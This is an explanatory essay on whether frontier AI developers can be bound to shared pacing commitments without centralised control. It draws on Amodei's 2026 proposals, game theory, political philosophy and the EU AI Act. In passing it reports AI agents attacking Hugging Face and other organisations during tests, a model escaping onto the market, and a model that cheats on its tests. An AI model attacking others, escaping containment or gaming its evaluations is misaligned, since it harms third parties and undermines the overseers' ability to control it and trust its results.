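# Whether AI developers can be bound by collective commitments without centralised control

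## What binding commitments and centralised control mean

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. Only a handful exist, and they compete hard. In September 2026 the heads of several of them said that AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. To slow down together, they would need a collective commitment, which is a promise that several developers make to one another or to the public about how they will build or release AI. A developer that breaks such a promise while the others keep it may gain a lead, but anyone strong enough to prevent this gains power over the technology.

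### The plan of September 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can catch up. He calls this pacing, and says it does not mean halting training. He was persuaded because AI systems had begun to help build their own successors (recursive self-improvement), and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July. His plan has three steps.

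In the first step, each frontier developer embeds a team of outside evaluators, who get ongoing access to its systems and staff, much like an employee's. Amodei suggests groups such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and cites as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The evaluators check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, regardless of what its rivals did.

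In step two, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, describes possible terms. If a model could exploit software vulnerabilities on its own at a certain success rate, its developer would have to obtain specified safety certifications before training it further or releasing it. Other limits could apply to the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. Such agreements between rivals may break competition law, so Amodei wants the government to mediate or to waive the rules.

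Step three is coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, which in practice means the United States and China. The Indian Express reports that Amodei would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and might later seek a mutual "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He thinks a full global pause is unlikely because compliance would be hard to verify. He also does not want American companies to slow down while Chinese ones remain free to advance.

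*The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026), an analysis in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, usefully distinguishes the first step, which binds the company that makes the promise, from the other two, which also bind its competitors through the state. The distinction is slightly too neat, since Amodei also asked governments to require the first step of every other frontier developer. But it does show that the difficulty starts with binding competitors, because a company can let inspectors in without anyone's help but cannot slow its rivals down alone.

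*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. Their leaders endorsed different things. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need for pacing and matched the promise on evaluators. A day later, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he added that companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". He also reshared an interview in which he had suggested that competitors review one another's models before release, according to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026).

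Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the direction was correct and the details needed work, and he pointed to his own July proposal for a standards body. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), the industry would fund the body and the federal government would oversee it. Outlook India observes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan in his reply, and the same seems true of Hassabis. The replies left open who would enforce a limit on pace.

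### Five powers inside enforcement

Enforcement consists of at least five powers, and different people can hold them:

- writing the rules;
- monitoring what developers do;
- judging whether a developer has broken a rule;
- penalising the breach;
- ordering a stop, for instance to a training run or a release.

With speed limits, for example, a legislature sets the limit, a camera or patrol car watches the traffic, a court decides who broke the law and fines them, and a police officer can pull a driver over on the spot. Stopping is listed separately from punishment because a fine comes after the event, which may be too late for a training run that might produce a dangerous system.

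The September proposals differ in the powers they would grant and who would hold them. Embedded evaluators would monitor a company and could find that it had skipped a safeguard. Il Foglio notes that Anthropic's evaluators would have the right to publish bad news, but step one gives them no power to fine the company or halt its work. Musk's idea would have competitors do the monitoring. Hassabis's standards body would write test protocols and help to run the tests. Its reviews would be voluntary at first but could later become binding rules on access to the most powerful systems, which would give the body something close to a power to stop.

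Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined legislation built on five principles. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes what they would involve. An authority, following a clear procedure, could block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses unacceptable risk. Developers would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency could extend the wait. Government bodies or government-approved private testers would test the models. States could set stricter rules than the federal minimum in many areas, and companies would still be liable for harm they cause through negligence.

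In under three months, Amodei went from offering to give up one power over his own company to proposing that the state hold or assign most of the five. Under his proposal, legislators would write the main rules, several kinds of inspector would monitor, and courts would still award damages, so no single office would hold all five powers.

### When control counts as centralised

From here on, control is centralised when one body holds most of the five powers with wide discretion, and the developers under it cannot contest its decisions, replace it or leave. A body has wide discretion when it decides mostly by its own judgement rather than by following rules.

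Centralisation comes in degrees, and the number of powers an agency holds is a crude measure of it. One agency might hold all five powers, but with a statute that lists the tests a model must pass, a thirty-day limit on its decisions, a court that can overturn them, and a legislature that can abolish the agency. Another might only have the power to stop training runs, but could use it whenever it thought a model unsafe, without giving reasons or hearing appeals. Neither meets the full definition, but many people would reasonably fear the second more, because an agency that can stop one company's training run and let another's continue can decide which company leads.

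Of the items on the list, the freedom to leave is the hardest to reconcile with a binding commitment. A developer that can leave as soon as a rule works against its interests has not bound itself to anything. A binding commitment therefore has to make leaving slow or expensive, for example by requiring a year's notice or the loss of a large deposit. Because developers must give up some freedom to leave, their protection against a bad enforcer has to come mostly from appeals, limits on the enforcer's discretion, and the power to replace it.

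Four kinds of body could end up with centralised control of frontier AI.

A government is the most obvious central authority. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could already require American companies to pace their AI development, and that this would take little time to set up. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill to create a cabinet-level agency to police AI, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026).

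A world agency would be the most extreme form of Amodei's third step. Coordination between governments does not create one unless states also give it the power to write rules, inspect sites and impose penalties.

The critics saw a cartel of leading firms in the plan. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, and Aidan Gomez of the Canadian developer Cohere both used the word, and Gomez objected to a few dominant companies setting the terms for everyone else. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the evaluators but added that control must not rest with "a handful of entities".

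The last candidate is a single developer. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia has accused Amodei of wanting to control the whole industry, which Amodei called an "outrageous lie". But a single developer could come to dominate without anybody planning it, if no commitment is enforced and recursive self-improvement gives one company a lead that its rivals can't close. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman wrote with his co-founder Greg Brockman, credits competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power. Competition can do this only while the competitors stay close to one another.

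### Two senses of "without centralised control"

Perhaps the companies could simply sign a contract. Suppose two developers agree to train no model above a certain size for a year, and agree that whoever breaks the deal pays the other $10 billion. One of them breaks it and refuses to pay. The other sues, a judge orders payment, and if the money still does not arrive, officers acting for the court seize assets. Take the courts away and what remains is a promise with a number attached. (The courts might also refuse to help, since an agreement between rivals to slow down may itself be illegal.)

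A contract therefore relies on a superior enforcer that already exists. Yet few people would say that a contract puts an industry under centralised control. The parties wrote the rule themselves, and the court did not supervise them. It judged one dispute and imposed one penalty, under general law and subject to appeal.

This gives "without centralised control" two senses, and most confusion about the subject comes from sliding between them.

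In the strict sense, "without centralised control" means that no higher authority, such as a court, regulator or state, enforces the commitment. Developers keep it because it suits them, because they care about their reputations, or because they can retaliate against one another. In the weaker sense, it means that no new body has wide discretion over AI, though courts, narrow statutes and inspectors with limited briefs are allowed.

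The objection that contracts rest on state power applies only to the strict version, and showing that courts and auditors could police an agreement supports only the weaker one. Altman's remark about not waiting for legislation is close to the strict version, at least as a way to begin. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, took a similar position in July. He was one of 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies who asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. In his own comment, he said he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Amodei's November outline does not fit the strict version. Whether it fits the weaker one depends on how tightly the "clear procedure" would constrain the authority that can block a model.

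### A race between two companies

Whether developers need an enforcer above them depends partly on what each of them wants. A small game theory model makes this precise. Two companies each decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race or hold back. The table shows the payoff to the company choosing the row, and the same table applies to its rival.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
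|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 5 | 1 |

If its rival holds back, a company gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, so both companies race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the name to the AI companies. The employees' statement describes the same pressure, with each company and each country facing intense competition not to slow down alone.

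A promise changes none of these numbers. Even if both companies sincerely agree to hold back, each still does better by racing later. A penalty reduces what a company gets from racing by some amount *p*. Against a rival that holds back, racing then brings 5 − *p*, which is less than 3 only if *p* is more than 2. Against a rival that races, it brings 1 − *p*, which is less than 0 only if *p* is more than 1. With a penalty above 2, holding back is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does.

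A penalty between 1 and 2 deters only one of the two companies. At 1.5, a company whose rival holds back gets 3.5 by racing, compared with 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets −0.5 by racing, compared with 0 by holding back. The stable outcome is therefore for one company to race and pay the fine while the other holds back. A weak penalty can thus leave the compliant company with 0, when it would have got 1 if both had raced without a penalty.

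Detection matters as much as the size of the fine. If monitors catch a breach only half the time, the fine has to exceed 4 to have the same average effect. If they catch a quarter of breaches, it has to exceed 8. A body that penalises without anyone monitoring well needs enormous fines, and in a game with one round somebody other than the two players has to collect them. (When the same companies meet repeatedly, each can punish the other by racing next time.)

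With the other payoffs unchanged, racing ahead of a rival that holds back might be worth 2 instead of 5. A developer could value it this way if it believed that a system built in a hurry might escape its control, so that coming first was worth less than arriving slowly together.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

A company's best reply is now to hold back if its rival does, though it is still to race if its rival races. Both holding back and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, and which one the companies reach depends on what each expects of the other. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If a company puts the chance that its rival holds back at *q*, holding back has an average payoff of 3*q* and racing has one of 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better when *q* is above one half.

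That threshold rises with *T*, the payoff from racing while the other company holds back. The confidence a company needs is 1/(4 − *T*), which is 50 per cent when *T* is 2, about 67 per cent at 2.5 and about 91 per cent at 2.9. At 3 the company must be certain, and above 3 no amount of confidence is enough, so the dilemma returns.

Below 3, then, nobody has to punish anybody. The companies need good evidence about each other, and each needs to know that the other has it, because each should expect a rival that doubts it to race. Schulman gave "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms" as his reason for signing. Embedded evaluators only monitor, but in an assurance game monitoring may be all that is missing. A commitment could then hold even in the strict sense, with no superior enforcer.

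Some developers talk as if they were in this game. An article in Lawfare quotes a market-leading company as expecting to slow down or temporarily pause if others at or near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". Taken at face value, the statement means that the company ranks holding back together above racing ahead alone. But a company with a 5 in its table would say the same thing, because it gains if its rival believes the statement and holds back.

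Il Foglio argues that a signal means something when sending it requires a sacrifice. By that standard, Anthropic's later conduct is a more meaningful signal than anyone's declaration. Mynavi News reports that the company moved the start of pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. But six weeks is short, small-scale research continued, and Anthropic wanted the time to protect its models against theft and improve their behaviour. The delay shows that a developer will give up some speed for safety, but it is little evidence of what the same developer would do if a decisive lead were within reach.

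Real developers also differ from one another, which the two tables don't show. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a more elaborate model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. It considers the gap in capability between two racers, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. These factors produce four situations. In one both sides pause, and in another both race. In a third, called Trust, both would rather pause but each fears that the other will take advantage, much as in the assurance game. In the fourth, Subversion, the leader pauses and the side behind races to catch up. The column treats Amodei's view of China as a case of Subversion, because he assumes that the side behind will not stop.

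The same thing can happen among companies in one country. If one of two companies has a payoff of 5 for racing ahead and the other has a payoff of 2, the first races no matter what. The second, if it knows this, races too, even though it prefers mutual restraint. With four developers, a single one that thinks the danger is exaggerated could be enough to make the other three resume racing. Amodei's own case for regulation rests on this possibility. In a passage that The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes, he says that regulation covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Evidence about the other three will not change such a developer's behaviour, and a contract does not bind it, because it never has to sign.

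## The case for a public authority with power to compel

The classic answer to a developer that refuses to sign a collective commitment is an authority that nobody can opt out of. Thomas Hobbes argued for one in *Leviathan* (1651), written during the English civil wars. He was writing about people rather than companies, but his argument applies to any parties that can harm one another and cannot be sure of one another's intentions. It has six steps.

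1. People are roughly equal in their power to do harm, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with allies.
2. They often want the same things and cannot all have them.
3. With nobody to protect them, they have reason to strike first. This includes those who would happily live within modest limits, because they cannot tell which of their neighbours would not.
4. Promises do not help. Whoever keeps a bargain first has no assurance that the other side will follow, so a reasonable suspicion is enough to cancel it.
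5. Small alliances do not help either, because a few more people on the other side can tip the balance.
6. Everyone must therefore hand the right to govern themselves to one person or assembly, on condition that everyone else does so too. This sovereign makes the rules, judges disputes and punishes offenders, and Hobbes thought it had to hold these powers together.

"Covenants, without the sword, are but words," he wrote.

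Steps three and four describe much the same trap as the assurance game. A public authority's power to compel helps a company caught in that trap even if the authority never uses it. Once everyone knows that defection would be punished, a cautious developer can hold back without relying on the goodwill of the least cautious one.

Hobbes also gave an argument against his own position. He imagined a "Fool" who breaks his promises whenever it benefits him, and answered that nobody would knowingly accept him into an alliance again. If that is right, exclusion can punish a breach without a sovereign, and it should work best in a small industry where everyone knows who broke the deal. But exclusion only works on someone who will need allies later, and a developer that gained a decisive lead by breaking the deal might not need any.

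### Olson and Hardin on shared goods

The economist Mancur Olson reached a similar conclusion in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) without assuming that anyone is afraid. He studied goods that benefit every member of a group, including those who did not help pay for them. Suppose a tool for detecting stolen AI models would cost $30 million and save the industry $100 million, split equally. With three developers, each would save about $33 million, so any of them would gain by paying for the tool alone. With four, each would save only $25 million, so none would pay for it alone, even though the group would gain a net $70 million from having it. Olson thought large groups need either coercion or private rewards for members who contribute.

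Olson argued that small groups sometimes cooperate voluntarily, partly because members notice when one of them stops contributing. Frontier developers are few, but they are also market rivals, which Olson treated differently. When firms agree to restrict their output, a firm outside the agreement profits from their restraint, so the agreement needs nearly all of them, and each holdout can demand large concessions for joining. Pacing looks more like this than like the detection tool, because a developer that keeps racing can take customers from those that slow down.

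In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain and bears only part of the damage. If the animal brings in 1 and does 2 in damage, shared equally among ten herdsmen, its owner gains 0.8 and the group loses 1. Hardin thought appeals to conscience backfire, because herdsmen who heed them end up worse off than those who do not. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected", and he gave taxes and parking fines as examples.

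If a developer releases a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, most of the people affected are outside the industry. A pact among developers is therefore not mutual agreement in Hardin's sense. A statute passed by an elected legislature comes much closer. This is the best reason for making the authority public, and it does not follow from Hobbes's argument or Olson's.

The three arguments rest on different assumptions:

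| | Numbers | Information | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hobbes** | Any number, since small alliances fail too | Nobody can be sure what others intend | Suspicion alone can undo a promise |
| **Olson** | Large groups fail, small ones may succeed | In a large group, nobody notices one member's shirking | Self-interest is enough to cause failure, without any malice |
| **Hardin** | Enough users that each bears little of the damage | An authority can see and count each person's use | Some people have a conscience, but they lose by following it |

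Frontier AI only partly fits the table. There are few developers, but they cannot see inside one another's training runs, so their information about each other is closer to what Hobbes assumed. Hardin's claim about conscience is disputable. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies became much more interested in the practice once a few candidates told them this. He calls this a "Race to the Top". If he is right, careful developers do not always lose ground, though he still wants a law.

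### From blocking releases to blocking training

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei set out his first plan for binding regulation in June 2026. President Trump had recently ordered federal agencies to develop a way of assessing frontier models, though the order was formally voluntary, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Amodei wanted something closer to the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. Qualified outsiders would have to test each powerful model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described his ideas as going far beyond anything under serious consideration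 in Washington.

In a framework that accompanied the essay, Anthropic (2026) filled in the details. The rules would cover a developer only if it met two conditions. It would have to train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, a count of the arithmetic done in training), and either its annual AI revenue would have to exceed $500 million or its annual AI research budget $1 billion. The agency could act against such a developer on four grounds:

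- it had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations;
- its evaluator was not independent or not qualified;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's had found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The remedies would run from fines to a ban on releasing further models, and in extreme cases to limits on models already in use. Anthropic also offered legislators several possible restraints on the agency. Legislators could require it to sue for every remedy rather than impose one itself. The exception would be temporary orders for imminent dangers, which would lapse unless a court upheld them. Legislators could also forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. Under all these restraints, the agency could still compel every large developer but would have very little discretion.

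The plan of November 2026 went further. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the whole frontier. Developers would have to assess a model when they start training it or using it internally, and the government's power to block, which in June had covered releases, would extend to training and internal use. In *AI*, an instalment of his technology newsletter, Parekh (2026) says that the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train. He also says that Amodei, who in September had considered limiting the computing power used for research, would now rather pace the frontier with capability thresholds. A model could not pass a threshold until its safety and security measures were good enough, and Amodei prefers this approach because it rewards developers for making models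 safer.

The June restraints seem unlikely to survive this change. A court can check fairly easily whether a developer published a report, but the agency would have to judge whether safeguards are good enough for a model that does not yet exist, which is partly a forecast. Amodei asks for a clear procedure, which governs how officials decide but may leave them a lot of discretion over what they decide. In June he acknowledged Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs.

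Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Anthropic's CEO still bases his case for compulsion on the risk that a single developer will hold out. Olson saw the same problem in markets.

Amodei would not give the federal government sole authority, however. States could still go beyond the federal floor, and people who are harmed could still sue under tort law, even if the company had complied with the new statute. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes these passages on his blog thezvi, agrees with both points. Liability isn't enough on its own, partly because it applies after the harm and partly because no company can pay damages that exceed its assets. But keeping it means that juries, state legislatures and state attorneys general would all keep some power over the same developers.

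### Who should write the law

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) shares this distrust of voluntary promises but draws a harsher conclusion. He thinks Amodei probably means what he says, but that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he will revise them when they get in its way. Karpf points out that banks have supervisors in their offices only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without government enforcement, he expects outside monitors to end up like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron. He also cites Lina Khan's argument that the Federal Trade Commission, which she used to chair, could already do much more to hold the AI industry liable.

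Karpf is less convincing when he says that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. Three months earlier Amodei had proposed mandatory tests and a government veto, and in November he wrote that nobody should treat self-regulation as a complete solution. The objection about who writes the rules is stronger, because an authority with power over every developer can still enforce rules that one of them drafted. According to a post by David Sacks in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), a safety bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress by October.

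Another limit of compulsion is that an agency can require a risk report but cannot easily make the developer write it candidly, and better-drafted rules may not fix this. Mowshowitz worries that any developer could game such reports, and says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another for its real decisions. He asks how the audits would be enforced.

### The European Commission's powers

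The European Union already has a public authority of this kind. Its AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces those rules through its AI Office. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers.

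The Commission's powers work in stages. It can first request documents under Article 91 of the Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that if the response is not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, which also allows the Commission to demand access to the source code. Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers can challenge these decisions in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

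The Commission therefore holds four of the five powers, since it monitors, judges, penalises and can order a stop. The EU's legislature wrote the main rules. The courts can overrule the Commission, and a developer can leave by not selling in Europe.

So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests in late August (on the 29th according to Mondaq, or the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). One set concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had attacked other organisations during tests. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites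 a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against the two companies could begin in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Those incidents have exposed a gap in the Act. Some lawyers argue that it covers models on the market but not models in testing, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during tests, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Even on this reading, the Commission would have little say over a developer that trains a model in California, keeps it contained, and uses it to build the next one. Amodei's speed limit is meant to control this conduct.

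The fines may also be too small. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August and that investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May. At that rate, the maximum fine of 3 per cent of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion. If breaking a rule raised the company's value by 1 per cent, its owners would gain nearly five times as much. Losing access to the European market would hurt much more, so the Commission's strength lies mainly in its power to restrict access. It has yet to show how readily it would use that power against an American company, and Newsit expects even an investigation to increase tension with Washington.

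### Locke's lions

John Locke thought Hobbes's absolute sovereign was worse than the disorder it was meant to end. In the second of his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), he mocked the idea that people would protect themselves from polecats and foxes but think it safe to be eaten by lions. He argued that someone at the mercy of one man who commands 100,000 others is much worse off than someone at the mercy of 100,000 separate men. Four racing developers are dangerous, but they at least compete with one another, whereas an official who could halt any of them at will would have no competitor.

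Locke still wanted people to live under an authority, because he thought the state of nature lacked a settled law, an impartial judge and a power to enforce the judge's decisions. He thought people form governments to get all three. In his scheme, the legislature makes general laws, others carry them out, and the people can replace a government that betrays their trust. He accepted the power to compel but objected to giving it to someone nobody could check.

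A public authority can be held to account without a final authority above it. A legislature can create an agency, courts can restrain it, politicians can appoint the judges, and voters can remove the politicians. Hobbes argued that anyone who can judge the sovereign is the real sovereign, and that someone must then judge that person, and so on without end. His argument assumes that authority is a hierarchy with someone at the top, but here it runs in a circle. Such systems are slow and sometimes deadlock, as Hobbes feared, but many countries have lived under them for a long time.

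### Queues, China and the size of the net

Sacks objects to an agency even if courts restrain it. In August he called Amodei's idea a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. He said that models would wait a long time for approval, that the United States would fall behind China, which would not adopt the same constraints, and that frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize". In September, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported his alternative. He said that Anthropic and OpenAI should slow down if they want to, without an antitrust waiver, and that product liability should discipline them.

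Queues are a risk that a simple deadline does not remove. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a different framework, in which the US government's AI testing centre would have to evaluate every frontier model before release but could not block it, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed a deadline. Testing would then be binding only if the centre had the staff and tools to keep up. If the model had to wait instead, an understaffed agency could block it simply by being slow. Licensed private testers, which Amodei would allow, would add capacity. Supporters of pacing may accept some delay, but they should be concerned if it is unequal, because a developer that waits two weeks gains an advantage over a rival that waits four months.

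Kahn answers the China argument by saying that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, and that the United States won the Cold War while regulating nuclear material fairly strictly. The first point is weak, since labelling rules do not slow training. The second shows that safety rules and strategic success can coexist, but not how much delay a country can tolerate. Amodei's answer is to keep advanced chips from China and protect American models against theft, which would preserve a lead and so give American developers time to comply with safety rules. Neither narrow drafting nor judicial review solves this problem, because no American authority can compel a Chinese developer. Hobbes saw the same limit among sovereigns, who have no sovereign above them and whom he compared to gladiators with their weapons pointed at one another.

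Sacks later narrowed his complaint, writing in October that some of the ideas in Anthropic's bill could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies". A few weeks later he said the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP was about a hundredth of what leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). A rule based on computing power alone would cover many smaller companies over time, but the June framework would exempt most of them through its second condition, on revenue or research spending. Legislators could settle this dispute over where to draw the line by raising the threshold.

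Sacks prefers to discipline developers through liability, which also depends on the state. Judges would decide what counts as a defective model and order companies to pay. He rejects advance approval, but he accepts that a public authority may compel a developer once someone has suffered harm.

### How much of Hobbes is left

Amodei's side can answer Locke and Sacks in three ways. A statute can limit the agency to a short list of catastrophic risks. Courts can review what it does or, as in the strictest version of the June framework, decide every remedy themselves. Divided government makes it hard for any one party to expand the agency's powers, and Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 while Trump remains president. That division may also prevent the agency's creation. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto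 any AI regulation, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.

These replies concede that the powers to regulate developers can be divided. Under the June framework with all its restraints, legislators write the rules, private or public evaluators monitor compliance, courts decide on breaches and penalties, and states and injured citizens can still act on their own. Hobbes insisted that one sovereign hold all these powers, but almost nobody in the American debate is asking for that. The remaining part of his argument is that no developer may opt out, which requires the law to cover every developer but does not require a single body to hold all the powers.

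The November plan makes this separation harder to maintain, because capability thresholds call for expert judgement about models still in training. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar finds Amodei's plan too weak and wants to outlaw AI that is too powerful for humans to control. A flat prohibition might leave officials less to decide, but someone would still have to decide which models it covers. If the agency orders a developer to stop training and the court takes three months to review the order, the developer loses those three months even if it wins.

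## The case against concentrating that power

Nobody checks an agency's order to stop a training run until a court reviews it. Critics of a single authority doubt that it would use such power wisely, and doubt even more that it would use it for the public's benefit. Their best arguments are older than AI and concern things like forests, railways and trade unions. The arguments apply to different powers, so someone who accepts them might still trust a central authority to inspect developers but not to shut them down.

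### What a central authority cannot know

In June Amodei acknowledged that regulators have limited information, a point that goes back to an old argument against central planning. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that an economy depends on knowledge of particular times and places, such as knowing that a machine is idle, a ship is sailing half empty, or a colleague has an unused skill. Statistics cannot convey this knowledge to a planning board, because compiling them means lumping together things whose differences matter. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot must make the decisions, and that they can learn most of what they need to know about everyone else from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users save tin without knowing why it became scarce.

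His argument applies to both writing rules and monitoring. An engineer may notice during a training run that a model has started to cheat on its tests, and may know from experience whether to worry. An agency that hears about it later sees only a score in a report, which leaves out the engineer's judgement.

But Hayek conceded that a body of experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, provided somebody can choose them well. Whether a model can help a novice make a virus is largely a scientific question. His argument also depends on prices. The price of tin rises as tin gets scarcer, but no price rises as a training run gets more dangerous, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the market. His essay is therefore a good argument against letting an agency direct research, but a poor one for leaving developers alone. A regulator could require developers to show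 that a model is safe without telling them how to make it safe. Hayek also disliked handing the planning to organised industries, which he called monopoly. Critics of the September plan made a similar complaint when they called it a cartel.

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott studied what happens when officials simplify something in order to govern it, which he called making it legible. Officials in early modern Europe valued forests by the timber they would yield, and ignored the fodder, fruit, resin and medicinal bark that people took from them. From about 1765, foresters in Prussia and Saxony began to remake the forests to fit their timber accounts, eventually planting rows of a single species. The first crop grew very well, but the second did badly because the simplified forest no longer replenished its soil.

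For AI, Scott's argument bears mainly on monitoring. The amount of arithmetic used in training is an attractive threshold for regulators because it is easy to count. But such a threshold would give developers a reason to shift their effort to methods that the count misses, such as letting a finished model work longer on each problem. Capability thresholds, which Amodei later preferred, avoid this problem, but a capability test is also a simplification, and developers can train models to pass it.

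In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott denied that he was making a case against the state. He thought state planning led to full-scale disaster only when four conditions coincided: officials simplified society, planners had too much faith in rational design, an authoritarian government forced the plan through, and civil society was too weak to resist. An American AI agency would meet the first condition and perhaps the second, so by Scott's account it would probably be clumsy but not disastrous. However, he also observed that wars and other crises tend to produce authoritarian government and weaken civil society, and a government might well order a pause in AI development during a crisis. The book does not support leaving AI to the market either, since Scott thought large-scale capitalism simplifies just as much as states do.

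### Who ends up in charge

An agency that knows enough may still serve the companies it regulates. The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. This is now called "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in the article. He reasoned that a favourable rule can be worth a great deal to an industry while costing each voter too little to be worth investigating. The industry can offer politicians votes and money, so it often gets the rule.

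Stigler thought that industries with political power most want protection from newcomers, because they would have to share a cash subsidy with anyone who joined the market. When he wrote, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and therefore competed with the trains.

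Frontier AI looks vulnerable to capture, which threatens first the power to write rules and then any licence that lets an agency stop a developer. Stigler conjectured that the more concentrated an industry is, the more it can spend on campaigning for legislation. In industries with many firms, he found, politics tends to favour the small ones. American oil import quotas, for instance, gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 per cent. Frontier AI has too few firms for small ones to have much political influence. If complying with a safety law cost $50 million a year, a developer with revenue of $65 billion would spend less than 0.1 per cent of it, while one that had just passed the $500 million threshold in Anthropic's June framework would spend 10 per cent.

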